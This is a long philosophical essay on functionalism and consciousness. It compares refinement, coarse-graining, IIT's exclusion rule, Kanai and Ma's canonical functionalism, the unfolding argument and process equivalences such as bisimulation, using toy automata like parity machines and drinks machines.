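Homomorphism has a direction, so a system can resemble a conscious system with organization C in two ways without matching it exactly. A refinement of C is a richer system that maps onto C, so it implements C and adds detail. A coarse-graining of C is a simpler system that C maps onto, and it keeps only some of the distinctions in C. A functionalist can treat these cases differently.

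Refinement is the easier case to accept, because implementation maps many physical states to one formal state and so is a kind of refinement. Anyone who holds that implementing C is enough for an experience must therefore expect that experience in systems that implement C and add detail.

According to Hanson and Walker, the Krohn–Rhodes theorem guarantees only a homomorphism from the one-way cascade onto the original automaton, since the cascade may need more states. If every whole-state refinement preserves experience, then every conscious finite automaton has a one-way counterpart with the same experience, which contradicts integrated information theory (IIT). A functionalist like Chalmers can also require the map to assign each component of C its own part of the richer system, though several states of that part may correspond to one state of the component. It is not obvious that the recorder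 meets this requirement, since its latest entry is in a new place after every tick.

A refinement may also have experiences that C does not. If we connect a second network to a brain so that it receives signals from the brain but sends none back, forgetting the second network is a homomorphism onto the brain's organization, just as we can forget the third bit of the longer shift register. A functionalist can conclude that the combined system has the brain's experience, but not that this is its only experience, since the larger system also has an organization of its own.

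Coarse-graining is a harder case. It can't always preserve experience, because the one-state automaton is a coarse-graining of every automaton. But a functionalist also can't say that it never does, since a neural description is a coarse-graining of a molecular one. If the neural organization is enough for experience, then a system that has it but lacks the molecular detail has the same experience. A functionalist might take a middle position, that a simpler system has a simpler experience. For example, a system that kept all of a brain's distinctions of brightness but dropped its distinctions of hue might see in shades of grey. Functionalism doesn't require this, however, because the discarded distinctions might have been necessary for any experience at all.

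A brain and its silicon copy fall under neither heading. Each has details the other lacks, such as membrane chemistry in the brain and electronic detail in the chips, so neither need map onto the other. They resemble each other because both map onto the same neural automaton. Chalmers's principle then amounts to the claim that two systems have the same experience if both refine a common automaton that is fine enough.

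### Nested automata and overlapping subjects

A system that implements an automaton also implements every coarse-graining of it. A tollbooth that counts coins in eights also counts them in fours and in twos. If counting in fours were enough for some experience, the tollbooth would have that experience in addition to any that came from counting in eights.

The same reasoning applies to people. Suppose a brain contains 20 neurons that receive signals but affect nothing else, including one another. If we ignore any subset of them, the rest of the brain still forms an automaton with its own rules. The brain therefore implements 2²⁰ nested automata, just over a million, and nearly all of them keep almost everything in the original. If each automaton were enough for a conscious subject, the brain would contain more than a million subjects.

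A functionalist can reply that these are a million descriptions of one subject, since the automata share all the neurons that do anything. This seems right for near-duplicates, but it is less convincing when a person's brain also implements a much simpler process that would be conscious if it ran alone. Chalmers suggests that mental properties belong to a pair of a system and a combinatorial-state automaton, which allows several subjects in that case. Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, also leave open that one system could have experiences at several grains, or levels of descriptive detail, at once. Anyone who wants fewer subjects needs a rule that excludes some of the automata.

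### Levels that run as processes of their own

Rosas and colleagues offer a way to find coarse descriptions of a system that are "causally closed", meaning that events at the coarse level account for everything that happens there. They use software as their model case. When a computer executes c = a + b, the value of c depends on the values of a and b, not on the spin of the electrons in the transistors. They do not propose the method as a theory of consciousness, but it narrows the choice of grain.

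The test for whether a coarse description Z of a detailed process X is closed compares two ways of grouping histories. The first puts two histories of X in the same group if they give the same probabilities for the whole future of Z. The second groups histories of Z by the same rule. Z is closed if the two sets of groups correspond one to one. Rosas and colleagues prove that this condition holds exactly when someone who knows the history of Z learns nothing more about its future from the history of X.

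They also connect closure to lumpability. Closed levels correspond to groupings that are strongly lumpable, which means that the merged process is memoryless whatever the starting probabilities. Weak lumpability, which requires this only for some starting probabilities, is not enough. In one of their examples, states 1 and 3 lead to 1 or 2 with equal probability, and states 2 and 4 lead to 3 or 4 with equal probability. If 1 and 2 are grouped as "heads" and 3 and 4 as "tails", and the chain is equally likely to start in any state, the sequence of heads and tails looks like tosses of a fair coin. The merged process looks self-contained only because of these starting probabilities. State 1 always leads to heads and state 2 always leads to tails, so someone who could see the hidden state could predict the next result, and someone who could set it could control that result.

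A simple model of a gas passes the test. Each of n molecules is in one of two connected chambers. At each step, a randomly chosen molecule moves to the other chamber with probability q. If z molecules are in the first chamber, the number there falls by one with probability qz/n and rises by one with probability q(n − z)/n. These probabilities don't depend on which molecules are in which chamber. With 40 molecules, about 1.1 trillion arrangements therefore reduce to 41 blocks, and the number of molecules in the first chamber is itself a Markov chain.

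Hopfield networks, a standard model of associative memory, are closer to a brain. The network stores patterns in the connections between its artificial neurons, and it recalls a pattern by settling into it. Rosas and colleagues show that the similarity between the present activity and each stored pattern determines the probabilities of every neuron's next state. The similarities therefore form a closed process, meaning that also knowing the individual neurons' states would not improve predictions of future similarities. If recall in the brain works this way, one part of mental life operates at a coarser grain than the neuron, which Chalmers's principle allows.

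However, closure does not pick out a single level. Rosas and colleagues describe a random walk over a network of communities that has three nested levels: the size of the walker's community, which community it is, and which member the walker is visiting. In general, the closed levels range from the most detailed process down to a machine with one state. Some closed levels also do very little. In one cellular automaton, a row of cells that repeatedly update according to their neighbors, whether the number of "on" cells is odd or even never changes, so that one bit is a closed process that stays constant.

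This way of identifying levels also ignores some differences that might matter to experience. Rosas and colleagues treat two copies of one process within a system as the same computation, while Kanai and Ma hold that two physically distinct realizations are two instances of it. Because the method works with whole states, it also finds the same hierarchy of levels in the two tollbooths, although a fault in one flip-flop affects them differently. Rosas and colleagues note that their causal conclusions hold only if we observe the detailed system completely. Otherwise, a level that seems closed may depend on something we left out.

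### The exclusion rule in integrated information theory

IIT has a rule that selects one level. Its proponents start from the claim that every experience is definite, with exactly the content it has. They infer that the physical basis of an experience must also be definite. Among overlapping sets of units, only the one with the highest system integrated information, φₛ, counts as a conscious entity.

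The competition covers grains as well as sets of units. Marshall, Findlay and colleagues (2025) explain in *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory* that a unit may combine several smaller units and may change its state only once over several smaller time steps. *Only what exists can cause* (2022) gives the example of minicolumns, groups of 100 to 1,000 neurons. If minicolumns are the units of a person's experience, single neurons, proteins and larger brain regions cannot also be units over the same tissue. Otherwise, the argument goes, the same causal power would be counted more than once.

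The exclusion rule removes the million overlapping subjects, but it also makes a system's experience depend on which description of the system has the highest φₛ. *Intrinsic cause-effect power* (2025) compares a pair of units that compute AND unreliably with the single larger unit they form. Which description has the higher φₛ depends on how reliable the units are. On this account, a slight change in the noise could move an experience from one grain to another.

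The argument for exclusion also seems too weak to establish the rule. My experience may have definite limits, but this does not rule out another experience, with its own definite limits, that overlaps with mine in the same brain. I could not detect such an experience by examining my own. To close this gap, proponents add the principle that, among competing candidates, only the one that exists the most really exists. Someone who starts from functionalism has no obvious reason to accept this principle.

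### A computer that simulates four units

Proponents of IIT use the theory to argue that simulating a conscious system need not reproduce its experience. In *Consciousness* (2015), Tononi and Koch compare a simulated brain to a simulated star, which does not bend space-time around the computer. They expected digital computers to have very low Φ. According to *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015), they reasoned that each transistor depends on only a tiny part of the machine, whatever program the machine runs.

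In *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024) work through an example in which a computer of 117 units simulates a target system of four binary units, P, Q, R and S. Four data registers hold the simulated states of the target's units, and other registers hold a program that encodes its transition table. A selector circuit looks up the next state, and a buffer holds the result until a clock lets the data registers change. The computer needs eight updates for each step of the target, and its simulated states follow the same sequence as the target's indefinitely.

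If we look at the computer only once every eight updates and forget everything except the data registers, we get the target back exactly. (Whether several machine steps may count as one is a question about process equivalences.) The computer is therefore a refinement of the target, but IIT treats them very differently:

| | Target | Computer |
|---|---|---|
| Number of units | 4 | 117 |
| As a whole | One integrated entity | φₛ of zero |
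| Conscious entities on IIT | One, with high Φ for its size | 24, each with Φ of 6 or less |

The result holds across the computer's states. Findlay and colleagues then had the computer simulate another four-unit system that follows different rules. The new target's causal structure differed substantially from the first's, but the computer's remained simple and much the same. They conclude that even a computer that simulated the neurons in our brains might not have our experience.

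Marshall and colleagues report that analyzing the computer at coarser grains does not change their conclusion about it. One reason is that the larger units that pass IIT's tests do not correspond to the variables the computer simulates. Another is that all causal influence passes through a few bottlenecks. They limit the conclusion to conventional architectures of this kind and propose applying the same analysis to neuromorphic hardware, whose parallel organization is more like a brain's.

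This example challenges functionalism more directly than the tollbooths, which do not match their target part by part. The simulated system does, if eight updates can count as one step. Each of the four units has its own register, and flipping Q's register at the start of a cycle changes the next simulated state exactly as flipping Q would change the target's. If the four units were a conscious system and this grain was fine enough, Chalmers would have to expect the computer to have the same experience, but according to IIT it would not.

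The functionalist reply is that Findlay and colleagues have shown only that Φ is not invariant under refinement. If Φ measures experience, then experience isn't invariant either, but whether Φ measures experience is the point in dispute. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* accepts that more sophisticated AI will not settle the dispute, and looks instead to how well each theory explains human consciousness.

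Kanai and Ma also object to how IIT chooses its units. They argue that taking a computer's hardware elements as the units is already a choice made from outside, since the system's own organization might be clearer in combinations of those elements. They also do not assume exclusion. Without it, the simulated level could have its own experience whatever happens at the hardware level, so they think the conclusion about simulations depends on whether exclusion is true.

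However, dropping exclusion does not seem to be enough. According to Marshall and colleagues, the simulated variables don't qualify as units, so they would have no Φ even without exclusion. A functionalist must also reject IIT's tests for what can be a unit.

Under Kanai and Ma's tests, a grouping of physical states belongs to the system itself if it is lumpable, physical processes support the transitions between blocks, interventions have systematic effects on them, the structure survives relabeling, and the system's causal dynamics determine what each block is. Kanai and Ma do not claim that ordinary computers pass. Ma and Kanai's related *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) concludes that being digital does not rule a system out but is not enough to qualify it. A system fails, for instance, if it reproduces the surface dynamics but responds in a degenerate way to interventions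 on its intermediate states.

Several groupings of one system can pass these tests, and Kanai and Ma acknowledge that their framework gives no way to select among them. They call this the grain-selection problem and suggest that a measure such as integrated information could eventually be used to solve it. But if only the grain with the highest score counts, this amounts to exclusion, and a simulated mind could again be ruled out because the hardware that runs it scores higher. If every grain that passes counts, the functionalist can keep the simulated mind but has to accept subjects at the other grains too.

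## Bisimulation and the merging of redundant states

A functionalist who wants one privileged grain, but doubts that integration should select it, could keep only the differences between states that might eventually affect what the system does. Automata theory has an exact version of this idea, based on a relation called bisimulation, which compares two machines step by step and does not need a map from either machine onto the other.

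Let M and N be automata with the same inputs. A relation R pairs states of M with states of N, and one state may have several partners. R is a bisimulation if two conditions hold whenever it pairs a state q of M with a state r of N:

- For every input, M in state q and N in state r give the same output.
- For every input, the next state of M and the next state of N are again partners under R.

Two states are bisimilar if some bisimulation pairs them, and two machines are bisimilar if their starting states are. When the same input can lead to several possible next states, each machine must be able to match every step the other could take.

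A homomorphism that preserves outputs always gives a bisimulation, which pairs each state with the state it maps to. The converse fails even for very small machines. In *Kleene Algebra*, Kappé, Silva and Wagemaker (2025) give an example with two machines whose only input is a button and whose output never changes. Each press switches one machine between X0 and X1 and moves the other around a cycle of Y0, Y1 and Y2.

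A homomorphism that mapped X0 to Y0 would have to map X1 to Y1. One more press returns the smaller machine to X0 but takes the larger one to Y2, so X0 would have to map to both Y0 and Y2. In the other direction, a homomorphism that mapped Y0 to X0 would have to map Y1 to X1 and Y2 to X0, and the next press would require Y0 to map to X1 as well. Other starting choices fail in the same way.

Yet the relation that pairs every X with every Y is a bisimulation, because the outputs never differ and every next pair is already in the relation. If the machines start in X0 and Y0, they pass through all six pairs before returning to X0 and Y0 together. The six pairs therefore form a common refinement, a cycle that maps onto both machines. The machines also have a common quotient, a one-state automaton with the same constant output, although neither machine maps onto the other. If a lamp lit up only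 in X0 and Y0, it would light on every second press in one machine and every third in the other, and the machines would no longer be bisimilar.

Bisimulation matches two machines step by step, but if the machines are deterministic, meaning that the state and the input fix the next state, the comparison depends only on their outputs. Suppose states q and r give the same outputs for every sequence of inputs. After any input i, their next states must also agree on every sequence. If they gave different outputs for some sequence, q and r would give different outputs for that sequence with i placed in front. So "gives the same outputs for every sequence" is itself a bisimulation. Kappé and colleagues prove the general result for a broad class of machines that includes deterministic automata.

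The recorder, which stores its entire input history, is therefore bisimilar to the relay register. Deterministic machines are bisimilar whenever they produce the same outputs for the same inputs. Bisimilarity and sameness of outputs can differ only when a machine has more than one possible next step.

### Finding the smallest machine

Two states of the same machine can also be bisimilar. Merging all such states gives the quotient automaton, the smallest machine with the same behavior. To find it, we first put states with the same outputs into the same block. If some input sends two states in a block to different blocks, we separate them, repeating until no block splits. Each round of splitting adds at least one block, so a machine with n states needs at most n − 1 rounds.

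Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Canonical Functionalism*, illustrate the result with a machine that displays whether it has received an even or odd number of 1s:

| State | Next state on input 0 | Next state on input 1 | Display |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | b | c | even |
| b | a | d | even |
| c | d | a | odd |
| d | c | b | odd |

Grouping the states by output gives the blocks {a, b} and {c, d}. Input 0 keeps every state in its block, and input 1 sends every state to the other block. Neither block splits, so the four states merge into two.

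The relay register, by contrast, is already as small as it can be. Its outputs give the blocks {A, C} and {B, D}. Input 0 sends A to A and C to B, which are in different blocks, so we must separate A from C. It also sends B to A and D to B, so we must separate B from D, which leaves four distinct states.

Kanai and Ma describe the difference between a and b as one of implementation, but it carries information about the input. Suppose we build the parity machine from two bits, with a as 00, b as 01, c as 10 and d as 11. The first bit flips on every 1 and drives the display. The second bit flips on every 0, so it records whether the number of 0s has been even or odd. Minimization removes the second bit, but the states it distinguishes are redundant only in the sense that this bit does not affect the output.

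### Implementation without isomorphism

Scheutz argues in *Computational versus Causal Complexity* (2001) that a theory of implementation should be based on bisimulation rather than on an isomorphism between physical and computational states. On this view, bisimulation fits computing practice better and excludes unwanted implementations.

Miłkowski (2011), in *Beyond Formal Structure*, gives two reasons to reject a one-to-one match of states. It would require a computer to have no more physical states than the program has formal ones, but a sticker peeling off a laptop changes the laptop's physical state without affecting the word processor running on it. It would also let us invent physical states by combining real ones until there were enough to match any program. Chalmers's definition avoids the first problem by letting many physical states map to one formal state. It is meant to avoid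 the second by requiring transitions to hold even for inputs that never arrive, and by its condition on physical regions.

However, a many-to-one map helps only when the device has more states than the automaton. A single relay that flips on every 1, with a display that shows its position, gives the same outputs as the four-state parity machine. On Chalmers's definition, the relay does not implement the four-state table, because each physical state maps to one formal state and the relay has only two positions. If bisimilarity is enough, the relay does implement the table. Ordinary programming practice seems to favor this second answer, since we usually say that a compiler that removes an unused variable has still compiled our program.

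The drawback is that a theory of implementation no longer distinguishes the two parity machines. Any device that implements one also implements the other, so they count as equally complex computations, although one has a counter that the other lacks. Scheutz accepts that computational and causal complexity can differ in this way, and thinks this does not affect computationalism.

Functionalists have to decide whether the unused counter belongs to a system's causal organization. If it does, then knowing which automata a system implements, in Scheutz's sense, is not enough to determine its organization. If it doesn't, then a system can lose working parts without changing its organization, as long as the loss never affects its outputs.

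Miłkowski's examples support counting the parts. Machines built from equivalent models of computation can differ in causal complexity. In one example, a laptop running Linux emulates an old Mac, which runs an old word processor. The original Mac could run the same word processor, but it had no emulator that could break. Psychologists also use reaction times and the effects of brain damage to decide which of several equivalent computations a brain performs. Such evidence would be useless if equivalent machines were alike in every way that matters to the study of minds. But this shows only that the differences matter for explaining a system's speed and failures, not that they matter for experience.

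### Kanai and Ma's theorem

In *Canonical Functionalism*, Kanai and Ma propose building a functionalist theory of consciousness on the quotient. They discard the states that a system cannot reach from its starting state under any inputs, then merge the remaining states that no future input could distinguish. They call the result the system's canonical functional structure. They hold that two states with the same complete future behavior, even in different systems, have the same consciousness-relevant properties, which may include whether a state is conscious and what it is like.

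Any two deterministic systems with the same complete input-output behavior have isomorphic quotients. The isomorphism matches whole states, not their parts. The proof uses residual behaviors. The residual of an input history u is the rule that gives the system's output after every possible continuation of u. Two histories with the same residual leave the system in states that no future input can distinguish, and the quotient merges those states. The merged states therefore correspond one to one to the residuals, and a new input i moves the system from the residual of u to the residual of u followed by i. The residuals depend only on the outputs, so systems with the same outputs have the same residuals and the same quotient. The parity machine has two residuals, because the only thing about its past that affects its future display is whether it has received an even or odd number of 1s.

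The authors credit automata theory with the construction and add its use in stating functionalism. Many physical differences may be irrelevant to experience, and different observers can attach different meanings to the same states. The quotient doesn't depend on these differences or meanings. Once we have fixed the inputs and outputs, how the system would respond determines which states merge.

Kanai and Ma argue that their view differs from behaviorism because the quotient covers the responses a system would give to inputs it never receives. This separates it from a view about actual behavior, but the theorem implies that the quotient holds no information beyond the system's full set of behavioral dispositions. A philosopher who thought minds were nothing more than such dispositions could accept the same invariance claim.

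They also offer the quotient as a more precise version of Chalmers's organizational invariance. It is more precise, but it also makes a much stronger claim. The two tollbooth circuits have the same quotient but different combinatorial-state automata, so canonical functionalism implies that they have the same experience, and Chalmers's principle does not. In their later paper on simulated consciousness, Kanai and Ma call the construction incomplete and treat it as a limiting case of a broader view, because it makes lookup tables equivalent to the systems they imitate.

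### Whether merging preserves experience

The main argument that merging preserves experience is that nobody could detect a loss. If we replaced a conscious system with a machine built from its quotient, the new machine would respond to every possible sequence of inputs as the original would have, including questions about whether its experience had changed. If the experience did disappear, the machine would still describe it as before.

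This does not require every experience to produce behavior. Suppose someone sees a faint flash and forgets it within a second, and nobody asks about it. The brain state during the flash differs from the state without it if the person would have answered a question differently at the right moment. Merging would remove only experiences that no question could reveal at any time, and it is controversial whether there are any.

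The argument is less convincing when something cuts a system off from its outputs. Imagine a person with permanent and total paralysis whose brain otherwise works normally. If we count only movements as outputs, no input will ever change them, so all the brain's states are bisimilar and its quotient has one state. A stone that receives the same inputs and never responds has the same quotient, so canonical functionalism would imply that the person and the stone have the same experience. The functionalist can avoid this by counting some events inside the brain as outputs. They could also count an operation that repairs the nerves as an input, but then the person's present experience would depend on whether such a repair is possible.

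Merging may also remove features that theories of consciousness treat as important, such as the number of parts, feedback between parts and the format of memory. The parity machine loses its counter of 0s. Integrated information theory (IIT) assigns the two tollbooth circuits different values of Φ because only one has feedback, but their quotient has no parts between which feedback could occur. The recorder keeps each past input as a separate entry, while the relay register overwrites everything older than two ticks, yet their quotients are the same. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* adds that experience may depend on a continuing process in which a system's states shape its later states.

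Because the quotient has no parts, it also does not determine which machine to build. The tollbooth's eight states can be implemented as eight positions of one wheel or as any of thousands of three-bit circuits. This choice doesn't affect experience if experience depends only on the quotient, but if it depends on parts, the question of whether "the minimized system" has the original experience has no answer until someone chooses a design.

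### A complete lookup table

Lookup tables are the traditional test of functionalist theories that rely on outputs. Kanai and Ma distinguish two kinds. A simple table lists one output for each current input, so it cannot imitate the parity machine, whose display after a 1 depends on how many 1s came before. A complete table has an entry for every possible history of inputs. Each entry gives the output and points to the next entry for each new input.

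For the parity machine, the complete table has one entry for the empty history, two for histories of length one, four for length two, and so on. It needs 2,097,151 entries to cover every history of up to 20 inputs, and infinitely many to cover all histories. About half the entries are labeled "even" and the rest "odd". Any two entries with the same label lead to the same labels after the same inputs, so the infinite table merges into two states.

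If experience depends only on the quotient, the table has whatever experience the parity machine has, and a complete table of a person's responses has whatever experience the person has. Kanai and Ma argue that a functionalist who accepts the quotient as the relevant structure cannot deny that such a table is conscious just because it is a table, and that anyone who denies it must specify what else the table lacks. They do not claim that the table would be conscious.

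The table lacks parts that make a general difference to its output. Suppose a fault changes the label of a single entry from "even" to "odd". The display is wrong only if the inputs follow that one history, and it is right again at the next tick. In the two-bit machine, a fault that flips the first bit makes the display wrong at every tick from then on, whatever the inputs. The table stores each answer separately, while the bit carries forward information that all later answers use. This is a good reason to deny that the two have the same causal organization. A defender of the quotient can reply that faults lie outside the interface, so considering them changes the question. Each side is right about its own interface, so whether the two machines have the same causal organization depends on whether faults are a legitimate way of telling systems apart.

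Organizational invariance is a claim about any system with the right organization, including systems that nobody can build, so the table's size does not settle the matter either, even though no physical device could hold the complete table for a person.

### The unfolding argument

The unfolding argument concerns a less extreme case. A recurrent network, in which signals can return to units they came from, can often be replaced by a network without loops. We make a copy of the network for each tick and connect each copy to the next, so signals that would have gone around a loop go forward instead. The parity machine needs only one gate, which combines the stored bit with the new input and stores the result. Its unfolded version is a chain of gates. The seventh gate, for example, combines the seventh input with the sixth gate's result.

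Adrien Doerig, Aaron Schurger, Kathryn Hess and Michael Herzog used this construction in *The unfolding argument* (2019) against theories that identify consciousness with a kind of causal structure. Their targets include IIT and recurrent processing theory, which hold that one-way processing is unconscious and recurrent processing may be conscious. If these theories are correct, a recurrent network can be conscious while its unfolded copy is not. But the copy gives the same outputs, including the same reports about its experience, so it passes every behavioral test that the original passes. Doerig and colleagues conclude that such theories are either false or outside science.

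On Kanai and Ma's account, a recurrent network and its unfolded counterpart have the same quotient if their complete behavior is the same, and a canonical functionalist then has to treat them alike. Recurrence matters only through what it contributes to future behavior, such as memory and sensitivity to context, so an unfolded network that preserves all of that lacks nothing relevant.

Requiring their complete behavior to be the same is demanding. A chain of 20 parity gates gives the right answer for 20 inputs and has no gate for the next one. Any finite network without loops has such a limit, because each input leaves the network after a fixed number of ticks, while the parity of a sequence depends on every input in it. The chain and the original are therefore not bisimilar, since they agree only up to a time limit. A supporter of the argument can answer that people also have a time limit.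 At one copy per millisecond, unfolding a network for 100 years would take about 3.2 trillion copies, which is impractical to build but enough for an argument in principle.

Defenders of IIT shouldn't rely on the time limit, because IIT assigns different values of Φ even to the ripple counter and the feedback tollbooth, which match forever. The ripple counter has no feedback between its bits, although each bit keeps its own value from tick to tick.

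A second reply, as with the tollbooths, is that treating behavior as the evidence for consciousness assumes a view that these theories reject. On this reply, we do not learn that we are conscious by observing our own behavior, and a theory can start from what each of us knows directly. Herzog, Schurger and Doerig argue against this in *First-Person Experience Cannot Rescue Causal Structure Theories from the Unfolding Argument*. One difficulty for the reply is that other people can use my knowledge of my experience as evidence only if it leads to a report, and the unfolded copy would make the same report.

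Defenders can also point out that the networks differ physically and that experiments can reveal the difference. Suppose a gate fails and inverts its result every time. In the one-gate machine, the error occurs at every tick and each new error cancels the one before, so the display is alternately wrong and right. If the seventh gate in the unfolded chain fails in the same way, the display is right for six ticks and wrong from then on. No one disputes that such differences exist, but there is disagreement about whether they are evidence about experience, and the theory that makes them relevant is the one under test.

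Recurrent processing theory may be less vulnerable to the argument than IIT. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) points out that we can read it as a theory about computation or about physical causal structure. If it concerns physical structure, the unfolded network is unconscious because its components do not constrain each other. If recurrence is a property of the algorithm, it might survive in a network whose wiring has no loops, depending on when two networks count as running the same algorithm.

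The unfolding argument shows that experience cannot both depend on feedback and be the same whenever outputs are the same. It does not establish which claim to give up, and a defender of IIT can consistently reject the second.

### What the interface includes

The paralyzed person, the lookup table and the unfolded network all raise the same difficulty. Which states merge depends on the interface, meaning the inputs, outputs, interventions and readouts by which we may distinguish states. The parity machine has a different quotient for each choice of display:

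| What the display shows | Blocks | States in the quotient |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | {a, b, c, d} | 1 |
| Whether the number of 1s is even | {a, b}, {c, d} | 2 |
| Whether the number of 0s is even | {a, c}, {b, d} | 2 |
| Both | {a}, {b}, {c}, {d} | 4 |

The machine is the same in every row. Attaching a lamp to the second bit stops a from merging with b, even though the lamp doesn't change how the machine runs.

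Kanai and Ma accept that different inputs, outputs, interventions, timescales and links to the environment may give different quotients. They think the quotient still isn't arbitrary, because once someone has chosen the interface, the system's own dynamics fix which states merge. Their example is an elevator controller that might store the same state in either of two memory registers. If no possible interaction leads to different outputs, the two versions are functionally the same state. That seems right for passengers pressing buttons, but a technician who can read the registers directly could tell the versions apart.

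Bisimilarity can be as strict as component-wise isomorphism if the readouts reveal the state of every component. Suppose we attach a lamp to each component of two machines to show its state, and allow a separate dictionary for translating each lamp of one machine into a lamp of the other. Together the lamps identify the whole state, so each state can have only one partner, its part-by-part translation. If both machines can reach all their states, they are then bisimilar only if they match component by component. The two tollbooths are bisimilar when only the barrier is visible, but not when every component has a lamp.

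"The same up to bisimulation" can mean anything from sameness of outputs to sameness of parts, and the relation does not determine which parts to read. If we read too few, we would count the paralyzed person as having a one-state mind. If we read everything, down to the molecules, a brain would not match its silicon copy. In their later paper, Kanai and Ma leave the choice to theories of consciousness. If a theory holds that consciousness consists in making information widely available within the brain, we would look at how disrupting a shared workspace changes what specialized modules can access. If a theory instead emphasizes self-modeling, we would look at how changes to the self-model affect confidence, memory and action.

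A functionalist cannot establish that two systems have the same organization before asking which theory of consciousness is true, because the theory helps decide which readouts count. Someone who thinks feedback matters will include the parts that feed back among the readouts and find that the unfolded network differs from the original, while someone who thinks only behavior matters will leave those parts out and find no difference.

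## Process equivalences from traces to bisimulation

Bisimilarity and sameness of outputs can differ only for nondeterministic machines, which sometimes have more than one possible next step. The description of such a machine lists the possible next steps, but not which one will happen or how likely each is. In an example from Bisping's *Generalized Equivalence Checking of Concurrent Programs* (2025), two philosophers reach for the only fork at a table, and the model leaves open which of them will get it.

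Two drinks machines show how such openness affects sameness. Both take a coin and then serve one drink. In the open machine, the coin leads to a state where the user can choose tea or coffee. In the settled machine, the coin leads either to a state that offers only tea or to one that offers only coffee, and the user cannot influence which.

Computer scientists have many definitions of when two such processes are the same. Rob van Glabbeek ordered them by how finely they distinguish processes. *The Linear Time – Branching Time Spectrum* (van Glabbeek, 1990) compares eleven definitions, and a later version, *The Linear Time -- Branching Time Spectrum I*, compares fifteen. The coarsest depend only on the sequence of events (linear time), while the finest also depend on where the alternatives divide (branching time).

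### Four relations between drinks machines

Trace equivalence is the coarsest relation. A trace is any sequence of actions, finished or not, that a machine can perform from its starting state. Both machines have the same four traces: the empty sequence, coin, coin then tea, and coin then coffee. In the algebra of programs that Kappé and colleagues describe, the machines are written as coin·(tea + coffee) and coin·tea + coin·coffee. These expressions are equal by the distributive law, just as 2 × (3 + 4) equals 2 × 3 + 2 × 4.

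A failure is a trace together with a set of actions that the machine may refuse after it. After a coin, the settled machine may refuse coffee because it may be in its tea state, but the open machine cannot. The two machines therefore have different failures and are not failure equivalent.

One machine simulates another if it can match every step the other takes and then go on matching. The open machine simulates the settled one, since it can serve whichever drink the settled machine serves. The settled machine can't simulate the open one, because after a coin it can serve only one drink, and the open machine may serve the other. Simulation equivalence requires each machine to simulate the other, so the two machines are also not simulation equivalent. Bisimilarity requires a single pairing of states that works in both directions, so they are not bisimilar either.

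Failures equivalence and simulation equivalence distinguish different pairs of machines. Suppose a faulty copy of the open machine sometimes takes the coin and then offers nothing. The open machine and the faulty copy simulate each other, because any state can simulate one that does nothing. But only the faulty copy can refuse both drinks after a coin, so their failures differ.

In a variant of this example, the user must pull a lever between inserting the coin and getting the drink. In the early machine, the coin determines the drink, though the user can't see which, while in the late machine the pull determines it. After the coin, both machines accept only the lever, and after the lever, both offer one drink and refuse the other, so they have the same failures. However, the early machine can't simulate the late one, because after the coin it is bound to one drink while the late machine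 could still serve either.

Only bisimulation separates the last pair, the mixed machine and the late machine. In the mixed machine, the coin sometimes fixes the drink as tea with no outward sign and otherwise leaves the choice to the pull. The two machines simulate each other and have the same failures, but the mixed machine can reach a state after the coin from which coffee is impossible, and the late machine cannot.

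| Pair of machines | Traces | Failures | Simulation | Bisimulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open and settled | same | different | different | different |
| Open and faulty | same | different | same | different |
| Early and late lever | same | same | different | different |
| Late and mixed lever | same | same | same | different |

Van Glabbeek explains the relations through imagined experiments on a sealed box. To compare traces, the observer needs only a display that names the current action. To compare failures, the observer also has switches that block actions, and the display goes blank when the switches block every action the machine could take. To test simulation, the observer can copy the machine in its present state and experiment on the copies separately. For example, the observer could insert a coin into a lever machine, copy the machine, and pull the lever on both copies. If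 one copy serves tea and the other coffee, inserting the coin had not determined the drink.

Testing for bisimulation also requires the observer to be sure of having seen every possible outcome. Robin Milner, who devised this test, imagined that the weather determines which outcome occurs and that the observer controls the weather. Van Glabbeek reports the objection that this power is unrealistic, and that an observer who had it could learn more than bisimulation captures, such as which weather produces which outcome. So bisimulation is not the limit of what an observer could find out.

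### Why determinism removes the differences

Every relation in the spectrum lies between trace equivalence and bisimilarity. These two coincide for deterministic machines, so all the relations between them do too. Kanai and Ma's theorem concerns deterministic systems, so "the same complete future behavior" has only one meaning there. For the drinks machines, the phrase could refer to traces, failures or something finer.

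The spectrum matters to functionalism even if the physical world is deterministic, because functionalist descriptions leave out detail. Suppose the settled machine contains a counter that makes it alternate between tea and coffee. If the description includes the counter, the machine is deterministic. If it starts in the state where tea comes next, "coin then coffee" is not one of its traces, so trace equivalence is enough to distinguish it from the open machine. Omitting the counter merges two states that behave differently, which makes the described machine nondeterministic.

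The same thing can happen whenever a grouping of states is not lumpable, as when we describe the shift register by its second bit alone. A description of a brain that includes neurons but not molecules would be nondeterministic if a neuron sometimes fired and sometimes did not from the same described state. The choice among the relations would then matter for that description, even if the underlying physics is deterministic.

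### Hidden steps and slow simulators

A simulator may take thousands of steps for each step of its target, and most of the simulator's steps have no counterpart in the target. Process theory treats such steps as hidden, or silent, and has several versions of bisimilarity that ignore them.

Weak bisimilarity relaxes the matching rule by letting a visible step in one machine match the same visible step in the other with any number of hidden steps before and after it. A hidden step may match any number of hidden steps, including none. In *Branching Time and Abstraction*, van Glabbeek and Weijland propose a stricter version, branching bisimilarity, in which the hidden steps before the visible one must end in a state that is still a partner of the first machine's starting state. The visible step must then lead directly to a partner of the state that the first machine reached.

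For example, suppose a machine offers coffee after receiving a coin but may then silently switch to offering only tea. A second machine is otherwise identical, but the coin may also lead directly to the state that offers only tea. The two machines are weakly bisimilar because the first can match the direct route by accepting the coin and then taking the silent step. They are not branching bisimilar because the first machine always passes through a state in which coffee is still available, while the second can skip that state.

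Suppose that a deterministic target reads each input and changes state in one step, while its simulator needs 5,000 hidden steps after reading the input. We can pair each target state with the simulator state that encodes it and with all the intermediate states that lead there. The target matches each hidden step by doing nothing. To match the target's next input, the simulator finishes its hidden steps and then accepts that input. The two systems are weakly bisimilar, and also branching bisimilar, since every intermediate state keeps the same partner. Van Glabbeek and Weijland note that weak bisimilarity, branching bisimilarity and two versions between them coincide when one of the systems has no hidden steps. The same kind of pairing works for the computer that Findlay and colleagues analyze, if we count only the completed changes to its data registers as visible.

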